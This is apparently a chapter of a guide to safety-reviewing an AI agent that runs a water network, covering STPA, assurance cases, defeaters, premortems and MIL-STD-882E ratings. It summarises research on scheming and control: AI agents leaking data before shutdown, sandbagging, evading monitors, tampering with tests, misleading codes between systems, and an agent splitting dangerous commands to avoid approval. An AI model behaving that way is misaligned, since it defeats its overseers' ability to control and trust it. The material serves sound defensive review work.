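An attack tree can include only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier accepts this and suggests passing the tree to another person to extend, several times over months if necessary. Attack trees also don't naturally cover accidents, because the top of the tree is an attacker's goal and a careless planner who enters the wrong pump number has none. Safety engineers can put the accident at the top instead, as they do in fault tree analysis, but then they have to use probabilities instead of costs. Probabilities are harder to combine because the result depends on whether the faults are independent.

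### F2: one fault behind two safeguards

A dangerous command that is on the forbidden list and outside the agent's permissions gets through only if the filter and the permission service both fail. Suppose each fails to stop such a command 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

That is one dangerous command in 10,000. The engineers might reasonably decide that two cheap safeguards are as good as one very expensive one.

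But both load their settings from the configuration service. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that it has given them the wrong settings and disabled them together. In the remaining 99.5% of cases, they fail independently, as before. The chance that both fail is now

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.51%.

The filter and the permission service would both fail on 0.51% of dangerous commands, or roughly one in 200. That is about 51 times as many as the engineers expected. Nearly all the risk comes from the shared service. Making the filter and the permission service each ten times more reliable would reduce the joint failure rate only to 0.50%. Halving the rate of shared faults would reduce it to about 0.26%.

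The percentages are invented, and the company will rarely have good estimates before it has built anything, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even a shared fault that occurs once in 10,000 times would double the joint failure rate, because two independent failures coincide so rarely.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar dependency in an aircraft. The manufacturer of its lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke by opening certain valves. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves did not move and the smoke had no effective way out.

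Leveson and Thomas argue that traditional hazard analysis invites this kind of mistake because analysts estimate how often each component fails and then combine the estimates, which works only if the components operate independently. An attack tree can hide the same error. Reviewers who draw "defeat the filter" and "defeat the permission service" as two steps of an AND node will add up the effort for each, although an attacker who controls the configuration service can defeat both at once. They need to add an attack on that service as a separate branch.

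The reviewers record as F2 that the filter and the permission service share one configuration service, so a single fault can disable both. The fault may also affect the stop switch, which depends on the permission service, because settings that give the agent too many rights could also leave out the operators' rights. The reviewers should therefore trace every safeguard back to its settings, power supply, network and maintainers, and look for anything that more than one safeguard depends on.

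### STPA: following the commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is meant for accidents in which every part may have worked as specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed. Engineers expected the sensors on its legs to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. Although no component was broken, the software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

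The analysis has four stages. In the first, the people with a stake in the system decide which losses they cannot accept, and the analysts identify the hazards that could lead to them. For the water company, the loss might be that the hospital has no water, and the hazard might be that every route supplying it is closed. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get a constraint that the design must enforce, in this case that at least one route stays open. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. They also warn against including causes such as "the operator is distracted", because analysts who start from one cause may overlook others.

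They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The head of operations sets rules for the operators, the operators approve or stop what the agent does, and the agent operates the pumps and valves. Arrows pointing down show commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback. Each controller, whether a person or a program, has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. For example, an operator may believe a pump is running because it was running an hour ago.

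Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a flaw. The operators may be authorized to approve a valve closure but have no display of which other valves are already closed. Or two people may be able to stop the agent, and each may assume the other will.

In the third stage, the analysts ask how each command, or control action, could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it; gives it when doing so causes a hazard; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, if the command has a duration, stops it too soon or continues it for too long. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which are hazardous if they do not engage on landing, engage during a normal take-off, engage too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed enough.

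The description of an unsafe control action should include the circumstances, since braking is dangerous during take-off and necessary after landing. Analysts must also record the action even if another safeguard should prevent the harm. This requirement matters in a design review, where engineers tend to answer that the filter would catch a bad command. STPA requires analysts to assume the worst case, in which the filter might not catch it.

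In the final stage, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen and why a safe command might not take effect. For example, the automatic brakes might not engage because the wheel-speed reading briefly falls to zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the controller then treats the aircraft as already stopped. Designers can address a cause this specific, but they could do little with "brake failure". To cover attacks as well, analysts ask whether someone could falsify or block the reading.

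Writing scenarios is the least mechanical part, and newcomers often get stuck on it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly so that reviewers can check whether a set of scenarios is complete. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer prompts about AI for the same stage in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The prompts cover only a simple control loop in operation and leave out, among other things, systems with several AI agents. They cover most of what the water company plans, unless it later adds a second agent to order spare parts.

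STPA is well suited to finding flaws in authority, timing and feedback, including those that involve people, but it is less useful for anything that depends on physical position. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not normally include how close components are to each other or how a fire would spread. It therefore wouldn't show that the filter and the permission service run on computers in the same basement. The method also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas say its four categories of unsafe action are provably complete, but analysts can still leave a command out of the diagram or fail to think of a scenario.

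### Mylius's trial on an AI safety case

Leading AI companies say in their safety frameworks that they identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found no structured method in these frameworks and tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a candidate. He applied it to a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published earlier that year. The sketch concerns an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and has access to valuable code. The company doesn't know whether the agent is trustworthy, so it surrounds the agent with safeguards intended to work even if the agent is trying to cause harm.

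Mylius set the system boundary around the whole company, excluding the internet. He analysed the period when the agent is in use and excluded the testing beforehand. He chose one of six possible losses, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and one of eighteen hazards, the agent sending sensitive data to an outsider. His control structure includes software, the researcher who uses the agent, a person who audits its work, and the team responsible for the safeguards.

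One of that team's control actions is to shut the agent down. Mylius asked the four standard questions about this action and identified four possible failures. The team might fail to shut the agent down while it is sending out data, might shut it down when nothing has happened, might shut it down too late, or might keep it shut down long after dealing with the problem. He examined the late shutdown further and linked it to twelve of the eighteen hazards.

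In Mylius's loss scenario, the team detects an attempt to send out data but delays shutting down the agent because the company is under competitive pressure to finish an important project. Mylius gives several causes for the delay. The company's research goals conflict with its security rules. The team wrongly believes it can let the agent finish the task under closer observation. The security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers object, and the people deciding underestimate the harm a leak would do. The detection works and the shutdown presumably would too, so an engineer who tested both would still have no reason to expect a leak.

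Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. His example is better evidence that STPA can identify such causes than that an unstructured analysis would miss them. He did not have another team look for hazards in the same safety case without STPA, so we can't tell what that team would have missed. Commercial pressure is a familiar problem, and the team might have thought of it without drawing a diagram. Korbak and colleagues also didn't intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so a gap in it is weak evidence about how well unstructured analysis works.

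Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have produced similar results. He describes his four worked examples as a cross-section and does not claim that they are the most important. He recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. Google had already tried STPA on the reliability of its own services. Mylius shows that STPA can be applied to an AI safety architecture on paper, and that it leads an analyst to ask who has the authority to use a safeguard as well as whether the safeguard works.

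Mylius also expects the method's small, well-defined tasks to make it easier for language models to do part of the work. That could help with the tedious job of asking four questions about every command. He cites researchers who regard AI-written safety arguments as experimental until someone shows they are valid, so for now a person should check the models' answers.

### F1 and F3: approving and stopping

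The water company's reviewers can ask the same four questions about the two most important things its operators do.

| | Approve a high-risk command | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Nobody approves reopening a valve while a district has no water | Nobody stops the agent while it is closing the hospital's last supply route |
| Wrongly given | An operator approves closing one route while the hospital's other route is shut | An operator stops the agent halfway through a series of valve changes |
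| Mistimed | An operator approves a closure after another pump has broken down | An operator stops the agent after the hospital's tank has run dry |
| Wrong duration | An approval remains valid after the repair is finished | The agent stays off for so long that pumps miss essential repairs |

The reviewers reach F1 through the approval column. They return to the 900 daily requests that nobody has time to examine to find out why an operator might approve a dangerous closure. The plan has no rule for them, so the reviewers have to consider each way the requests could be handled.

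The operators could try to clear the queue anyway. In a ten-hour day, each operator has four minutes per request when handling 150 requests, but only one minute when handling 600. They would probably approve most requests unread. If they instead left the extra requests waiting, the queue would grow by 900 a day and reach 6,300 after a week, which is 21 days' work. An operator who approved the last of those requests would be relying on a description of the network from three weeks earlier. Rejecting the extra 900 each day would avoid both problems but would stop three quarters of the high-risk maintenance. Each choice puts the company in a different row of the table, and none provides the safeguard the company thinks it has.

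The reviewers record as F1 that operators cannot examine 900 of the 1,200 approval requests that arrive each day. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues mention a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. F1 is a passive loss of control and involves no attacker, so STRIDE gives reviewers no direct reason to look for it. The denial-of-service question might lead them to it by accident, if they asked how many false reports would overwhelm the operators and found that the operators were already overwhelmed without any.

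The reviewers ask who would use the stop switch in each row, and at what time of day. Leveson and Thomas advise checking a control structure for gaps in responsibilities. The plan assigns the switch to "the operators on duty", but the rota has both operators working from seven in the morning until five in the afternoon, so neither is on duty at night. The agent schedules its largest jobs then, when people use less water, and carries out commands that the operators approved during the day.

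If it closes the hospital's main valve at midnight, acting on an approval that nobody had time to consider, the hospital's four-hour tank runs dry at four in the morning. When the operators arrive at seven, the hospital has been without water for three hours, and a crew still has to reach the valve.

This is F3, in which nobody holds the stop switch at night. Testing the switch would not reveal this problem, because the switch works. If the company proposes to have an engineer on call, the reviewers should return to the causes in Mylius's scenario. An engineer woken at one in the morning needs an alarm that reaches a telephone, a way to sign in from home, enough information to tell a dangerous closure from a planned one, and permission to halt a night's maintenance without first waking the head of operations.

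## Testing the argument that the design is safe

The water company's engineers can accept F1, F2 and F3 and still believe the design is safe enough, because they have an argument that it is. Reviewers can test that argument by working out which step each flaw breaks and looking for steps that would fail even if every part worked as planned.

### Claims, inferences and evidence

A safety case usually has a main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it that should establish it, and evidence supporting the smallest claims. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a strict version called Assurance 2.0, which they developed with systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants in mind. They want every inference to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the claim above them must be true. If the smaller claims only make the claim above them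 likely, a claim is missing or the inference is wrong, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

Suppose the engineers want to show that human approval stops dangerous commands. They offer three smaller claims.

- The software holds every high-risk command until an operator approves it.
- An operator examines every request for approval.
- An operator who examines a dangerous request rejects it.

This argument is incomplete, because a dangerous command that nobody classed as high-risk would never reach an operator. The engineers also need the claim that every dangerous command is classed as high-risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side-claim, because it ensures that the other claims are enough to support the conclusion. The engineers had taken it for granted, and reviewers could not challenge it until somebody wrote it down.

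When assessing evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby separate the measurement from the useful conclusion someone draws from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from missions and asked statisticians where to add armour. Fuselages had 1.73 holes per square foot and engines had 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the count covered only planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines.

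The water company's rota shows that two operators are on duty from seven until five. The engineers use it as evidence that an operator examines every request, which is a different claim.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by what they attack. All three can be raised against the approval argument.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example at the water company |
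|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Operators cannot examine 900 of the 1,200 daily requests (F1) |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The figure of 150 requests per operator is a guess, because nobody has timed an operator |
| Undercutting | An inference | The agent splits a dangerous job into small commands, none of which counts as high-risk |

F1 defeats the claim that an operator examines every request. It doesn't prove that a dangerous command will get through, since the operators might happen to read the right 300 requests. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the main claim therefore becomes unsupported, not false. The reviewers don't have to prove that the design is dangerous, because the engineers have to show that approval works, and F1 means they can no longer do so.

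### From a doubt to a verdict

A reviewer may begin with only a vague feeling that something is wrong. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets reviewers attach such a doubt to any claim, inference or piece of evidence. Until someone investigates the doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top-level claim.

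The investigation can end in three ways. If the developers refute the doubt, they keep it on record because a later reviewer may have the same worry. If the doubt is justified, they must change the argument and perhaps the system, unless the doubt is insignificant, in which case they may accept it as a residual risk. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons whenever someone dismisses a doubt, so that reviewers can check them.

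A refutation can itself be wrong. Suppose the engineers answer F1 by claiming that 1,000 of the 1,200 requests will be repeats of one routine job, which an operator can examine as a group. That would leave 201 items a day, within the operators' capacity of 300. The answer would refute F1 if it were true, but the engineers haven't built the agent yet, so they have no requests to count. The reviewers therefore attach a defeater to the answer, and F1 stands.

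Reviewers also have to decide how much a piece of evidence is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures from confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports claims. One, which the statistician I. J. Good used, compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

A result near zero means the evidence barely distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the company plans to test approval by giving the operators twenty requests in a quiet hour, one of them dangerous. If approval will work in service, they might pass this test 95% of the time. If it won't, they might pass 80% of the time, because the problem is long queues, which a quiet hour doesn't produce. The measure (using logarithms to base 10) is log(0.95 / 0.80), or about 0.07. A test with a full day's requests might have pass rates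 of 90% and 10%, which gives log(0.90 / 0.10), or about 0.95. The percentages are guesses, but the company can use them to see, before running either test, that the quiet hour would provide almost no evidence.

Calculated confidence in a whole safety case deserves less trust. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, all of which could produce implausible results. With Bloomfield and Rushby's own simple methods, deleting part of the argument and its evidence raised the calculated confidence, because there were fewer doubts to add up. They stopped recommending those methods for general use in August 2025.

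*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler score, the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. A case could get a high score, such as nine out of ten, with F1 still unresolved. Developers could also raise the score by inventing weak doubts and answering them. *Defeater Cards* warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

### Doubts that remain

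*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI. It treats a case as incomplete until developers have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, and it recommends dealing with the most significant defeaters first.

Before developers accept a doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to show that the chance of having judged it wrongly, combined with its worst possible consequence, falls below a threshold for concern. Developers must remove or reduce any doubt above the threshold, which is called significant. Doubts below it are minor, but many of them can add up. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, ten warnings that a person had to check by hand might be acceptable, but not a hundred. Minor doubts are manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. Trivial doubts can count as negligible even as a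 group.

An attentive operator at the water company may occasionally misread a request. That could be manageable if few requests are dangerous and a second safeguard would catch the mistake. F1 is significant because it affects three quarters of all requests.

### Counter-cases

Reviewers who attack one claim at a time can miss the combined effect of several flaws. Reviewers can also build a counter-case, which is a structured argument against the developers' conclusion. They may argue that the system is unsafe, or only that nobody has shown it to be safe.

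The water company's reviewers might claim that human approval does not protect the hospital at night. If an operator approves a request to close the main valve without reading it during the day (F1), nobody is there to stop the agent from closing the valve that night (F3). Hiring more people to read requests during the day would make this less likely, but the hospital would still depend on them never making a mistake.

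Some safety engineers distrust the risk case, which is similar to a counter-case and sets out why a system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. A counter-case instead leaves the developers' argument in place and gives them something specific to answer.

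### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports a trial of this procedure on a real AI safety case. Google DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It then cited Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on tasks that stood in for real scheming as evidence that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

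The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work. They first studied the method and separately noted their initial doubts. Next they examined the safety case's purpose and scope and checked its logic. For the logic check, two reviewers took one branch each and then criticised each other's work. The team then built a model of the system and developed four routes to harm. After that, some reviewers assessed the test results while others looked for counter-examples to the theory about stealth and awareness. Finally, they brainstormed counter-cases and developed the best three.

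The reviewers checked the argument's logic and published twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. One of the ten new ones was that a model with no situational awareness could still cause harm if its prompt supplied the information it needed. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold in the near future despite the weaknesses it had listed. It did not estimate those risks or explain why they were acceptable, which is enough on its own to make the case incomplete under Assurance 2.0.

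The theory about stealth depended on a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found a counter-example in the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Nobody had to hide anything, because the update went out through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed. The reviewers also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. That loss is below the $1 billion threshold in their own definition of severe harm.

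The CrowdStrike outage disproves DeepMind's claim about people as worded. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody at CrowdStrike intended to cause an outage, and a scheming model would still have to find a harmful change that passes review. But the outage shows that such changes exist, and a model might find one without exceptional stealth.

Barrett and colleagues found that two of DeepMind's five stealth tasks, in which the model had to cover its tracks or evade a monitoring system, provided most of the useful evidence. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks were versions of one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a job without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct awareness tests. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model lacked the measured abilities on these tasks, but only weak evidence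 that it would lack them in deployment. A deployed model might have memory, tools and repeated sessions that the tests left out.

They reported these judgements in words because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said doing this made them examine it from different angles, but they did not find the results of the exercise directly useful.

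The first counter-case was against relying on tests. The model might have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The tests also recorded only what the model did, so a model without situational awareness would look the same as one that had it and did not act on it. Testing alone also cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical industries require. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours this way would take about 115,000 years.

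Another counter-case targeted human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work or how quickly they could intervene. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can check, and many copies of one model may share the same fault. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The water company has a small version of this problem in F1.

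The remaining counter-case was that tests of a model cannot justify its deployment without evidence about the organisation that runs it. The developer may update the model after the tests, or commercial pressure may weaken oversight. The model might even tamper with the software that tests it. All three counter-cases were arguments that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm with the confidence it claimed, not that such harm would happen.

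DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues report no response to their findings, so readers don't know which defeaters DeepMind could have refuted.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a release, which it did not need to meet if DeepMind meant it as research. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent Assurance 2.0, so the report that the method worked well is not an independent assessment.

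Gemini 2.5 Pro also already existed at the time of the review, so the reviewers had test results that a design reviewer would lack. But they could have raised their objections to human oversight and to the missing evidence about the organisation before anyone trained the model. They could also have seen from a description of the awareness tasks that nine of them were nearly the same. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers generally for writing safety cases to justify a finished system instead of starting them at the beginning of development, when criticism can still change the design.

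### Builder and breaker

Bloomfield and colleagues explain what to do with a defeater but leave the search for defeaters to a separate document. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, used a simple way of searching in its work on eliciting latent knowledge in 2021 and 2022. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that training produces a dangerous result, and the builder must change the proposal or give it up. (AI safety via debate, an earlier proposal, has AI models argue the opposing sides.)

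ARC's example was an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. Information inside the system might show that the diamond is gone, while people looking at the screen see only the picture and think it is still there. ARC wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to use the information inside the system to answer questions truthfully.

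The builder might start by asking the reporter questions that people can answer and rewarding correct answers. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to say what a person would believe after watching the screen. That reporter would answer every training question correctly and then report that the diamond was safe when the thief fooled the camera. So the builder penalises complicated reporters, hoping that the truthful one is simpler. But the system might represent the world in such an unfamiliar way that translating its knowledge is harder than imitating a person. The truthful reporter would then be more complicated, and the penalty would favour the one that imitates a person.

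The breaker's counter-example has to describe what the system knows, what the reporter learns to say instead of the truth, and why the training fails to correct it. Saying only that the training might fail is not enough, because the builder needs to see which assumption to change. Neither of them has to train anything, so they can reject several ideas in an afternoon.

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197, awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, and gave 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. ARC grouped the main proposals by strategy and gave counter-examples to each. Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers helped another AI system, but the two systems could develop a code that was useful to them but misled people. Others proposed training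 a series of reporters on gradually stronger systems, but a small increase in strength might abruptly change how a system represents the world.

No proposal in the contest survived every counter-example. The contest showed that a small team could find objections to many proposals with little effort. It did not show how often the imagined failures would occur in real systems, and ARC's researchers accepted that a proposal with a known counter-example might still work in practice. Later in 2022, ARC turned to the related problem of detecting when a system predicts a good outcome for an unusual reason, such as a picture in front of the camera.

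### The premortem

Builders and breakers need to understand the technical proposal in detail. The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, needs less expertise. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that it has failed badly, and everyone spends a few minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have recorded them all. Afterwards, the project's manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

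The leader says that the plan has failed, not that it might, so nobody has to argue that failure is possible before explaining it. This can help people who would otherwise seem disloyal if they criticised a project that their manager supports. (Psychologists have also compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan in experiments.)

At the water company, the leader might announce that a year after launch, the hospital lost its water for six hours. A security specialist might blame a false repair report. An operator might write that everyone had stopped reading requests by the second month because the agent was nearly always right. A repair worker might add that the key to the valve chamber was in a van forty miles away. That would contradict the assumption that a crew can reach the valve within three hours, a problem reviewers couldn't find by studying a diagram of the software.

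The leader should include people who will operate and repair the system, and ask the most senior person to speak last, because the others may otherwise repeat that person's preferred explanation. This departs from Klein's procedure, in which the project's manager reads the first reason. The exercise produces only a list of imagined failures, so reviewers still have to trace each one through the design and link it to the claim or assumption it would defeat.

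### When a conceivable failure should block the plan

A good premortem may produce forty ways the hospital could lose its water, and the company cannot wait until all forty are impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to answer every credible doubt but allow them to accept small risks. ARC's breaker, by contrast, can defeat a proposal by describing a failure that is merely possible.

ARC had good reasons to be strict. It wanted a method that would still work on AI systems far more capable than any it could test, and when it rejected an idea, it lost only a few hours of thought. But the water company has to maintain its pumps whether or not it builds the agent, and the people who schedule maintenance now also make mistakes. If every conceivable failure could block a plan, the company would have to reject its current way of scheduling maintenance too.

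Engineers can make the opposite mistake by dismissing a failure because they have no evidence that it will happen, even though they have no evidence either way before they build the system.

The dispute over sandbagging shows how difficult the standard can be. Barrett and colleagues counted it as a gap that DeepMind had not proved its model was trying its best. DeepMind could fairly object that perhaps nobody can prove this about any current model. However, a model able to scheme would have a reason to fail these tests, and the whole safety case depended on the results. It would be more reasonable to ask DeepMind what it had done to detect deliberate failure, and whether its conclusion would still hold if some results were misleading. Barrett and colleagues found no answer to either question in the safety case.

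The water company can judge each scenario by the acceptance criterion it set before the review, which covers any single fault or dishonest person. Suppose one reviewer imagines that the agent learns to close the main valve through a series of small commands that need no approval. Nobody has seen the agent do this, but it requires only one fault, and every step is possible under the plan. The scenario should block the plan until the engineers change the design or show that a step would fail. Another reviewer imagines that someone bribes both operators on the night a flood cuts the road to the valve. This requires two dishonest people and a flood, so it falls outside the criterion, and the company can record it as a residual risk for the head of operations to accept or refuse.

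Reviewers should also ask whether anything would seek out the failure. A rare coincidence of faults stays rare if nobody is trying to cause it, but an attacker can look for the same gap every day, and so can an agent rewarded in training for finishing jobs on time. Treating command splitting as an unlikely accident would therefore be a mistake.

If the repair is easy, the company can make it without determining how likely the failure is. For example, requiring approval for every command that moves the hospital's main valve, even slightly, would take the operators a few minutes a day. If the burden of the repair would outweigh the agent's benefits, the reviewers should say exactly which assumption worries them and what observation would show whether it holds. A reviewer who cannot yet explain how the design could lead to harm can record the doubt, but the engineers need something more definite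 before they redesign the system.

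## Writing up findings and rating their severity

The engineers who have to fix F1 may read the write-up months after the review, and the board may read it without having seen a diagram of the system. If the write-up is vague, the engineers may fix the wrong thing, and the board won't know what risk it is accepting.

### What a finding should contain

Suppose a reviewer writes, "Human oversight of the agent is inadequate and may be unsafe at busy times." The engineers could agree and leave the plan unchanged, because the sentence doesn't specify how many requests are too many or what happens to those that nobody reads. The Department of the Air Force (2026), in safety rules for one of its test complexes, bans vague words such as "unsafe" from hazard descriptions. It also wants enough detail for a reader with little or no knowledge of the system to understand how an accident could happen.

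The reviewers could rewrite the complaint as a record with nine fields.

| Field | Entry for F1 |
|---|---|
| Affected component | The approval queue for high-risk commands |
| Violated assumption | An operator examines every request before approving it |
| Route to harm | The agent misreads a repair report and asks to close a valve that a district depends on. An operator who is trying to clear the queue approves the request unread. Pressure falls and dirty water enters the pipes |
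| Evidence | The engineers' forecast of 1,200 requests a day, their estimate of 150 per operator, and a rota with two operators |
| Consequence | At least three people need hospital treatment |
| Likelihood | Often during the agent's planned life of ten years, if one unread request in 100,000 is this dangerous |
| Confidence | High that the operators cannot keep up, but much lower in the figure of one in 100,000 |
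| Proposed change | Cap the agent's requests at the number the operators on duty can examine, and leave the other jobs to the people who schedule them now |
| Closing test | Operators work full shifts with a realistic load and reject the dangerous requests that testers have planted |

The engineers can dispute one line of this record without disputing the rest. If they offer to hire more operators, the reviewers can reply that the queue needs eight (1,200 divided by 150). If they find a better estimate of how many requests are dangerous, that changes the likelihood but not the violated assumption.

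The closing test needs a pass mark. Even if operators reject all twenty planted requests, they might still miss up to one dangerous request in seven, at 95% confidence. To show that they miss fewer than one in a hundred, they would have to reject about 300 in a row, with the planted requests spread over enough shifts that operators don't learn to expect them. Some findings need a much simpler test. For F3, the company could start by showing the reviewers a rota with a name against every hour of the night.

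When the water company receives the findings, it could add further fields from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard. These include the design version, who must act, and who accepts the remaining risk. The standard also keeps the initial rating unchanged beside the target rating, so readers can see how much of the improvement is still only planned.

One record should not cover too much. The Department of the Air Force requires a separate entry for each cause unless the same measures control the causes and their probabilities match. It also rates harm to people, equipment and the environment separately, because a measure that protects one may not protect another. For example, if an operator stops the agent halfway through a series of valve changes, the hospital may keep its water while a pump runs dry and burns out.

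### Severity and probability in MIL-STD-882E

Security teams often score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and researchers have proposed scales for AI systems. For a water network, the military standard is a good starting point because its scale begins with injuries and damage, whatever their cause.

The 2012 edition is still in force with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended text as the current version. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change added requirements on civilian harm and made minor corrections. Her list includes no change to the severity or probability levels. A replacement may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition still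 needed approval.

The standard has four severity categories, which also cover environmental damage. A single criterion is enough to put an accident in a category.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
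| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

Reviewers combine the severity with a probability level to get a code such as 1D, and look up the risk level in a matrix.

| Probability in the life of one system | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
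|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): so unlikely that one can assume it won't occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

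There is also a level F, for hazards that the designers have eliminated. Training and warnings can never justify a level F rating.

The reviewers estimate the probability of the accident, not of the flaw that causes it. For example, the approval queue overflows every day, but they have to estimate how often people fall ill as a result.

The reviewers also have to state the period a probability covers, because, as the Department of the Air Force points out, a probability means nothing without one. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing a death during the agent's ten-year life. Under the standard's verbal descriptions, that is "unlikely, but possible", which makes it Remote. An appendix to the standard gives example figures, in which Probable covers chances from 1% to just under 10%. If the reviewers apply those figures to the whole ten years, the same flaw is Probable. If they apply them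 to a single day, the chance is about 0.0014%, which is Remote. The risk level is High when the flaw is rated Probable and Serious when it is rated Remote. The standard accepts the verbal descriptions where no data exist, and the water company should use those, with ten years as the stated period.

The top category is also broad. An accident that kills one patient and one that kills a thousand people both count as catastrophic, so a developer worried about very large disasters would need to divide the category further.

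### Why multiplying the ratings can mislead

Many manufacturers and hospitals use a different method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts list the ways each part or step could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch), then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, writes that quality-improvement teams often use the largest number to choose which problem to work on.

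Detection has no counterpart in the military matrix, and analysts define it in different ways. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) describes it as the chance of detecting a failure in later tests. In *Risk Priority Number* (2014), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, the detection rating for weapon systems concerns the ability to notice that a problem has already occurred. An alarm on the hospital's tank would improve the Carnegie Mellon rating but would not help anyone find the flaw before launch.

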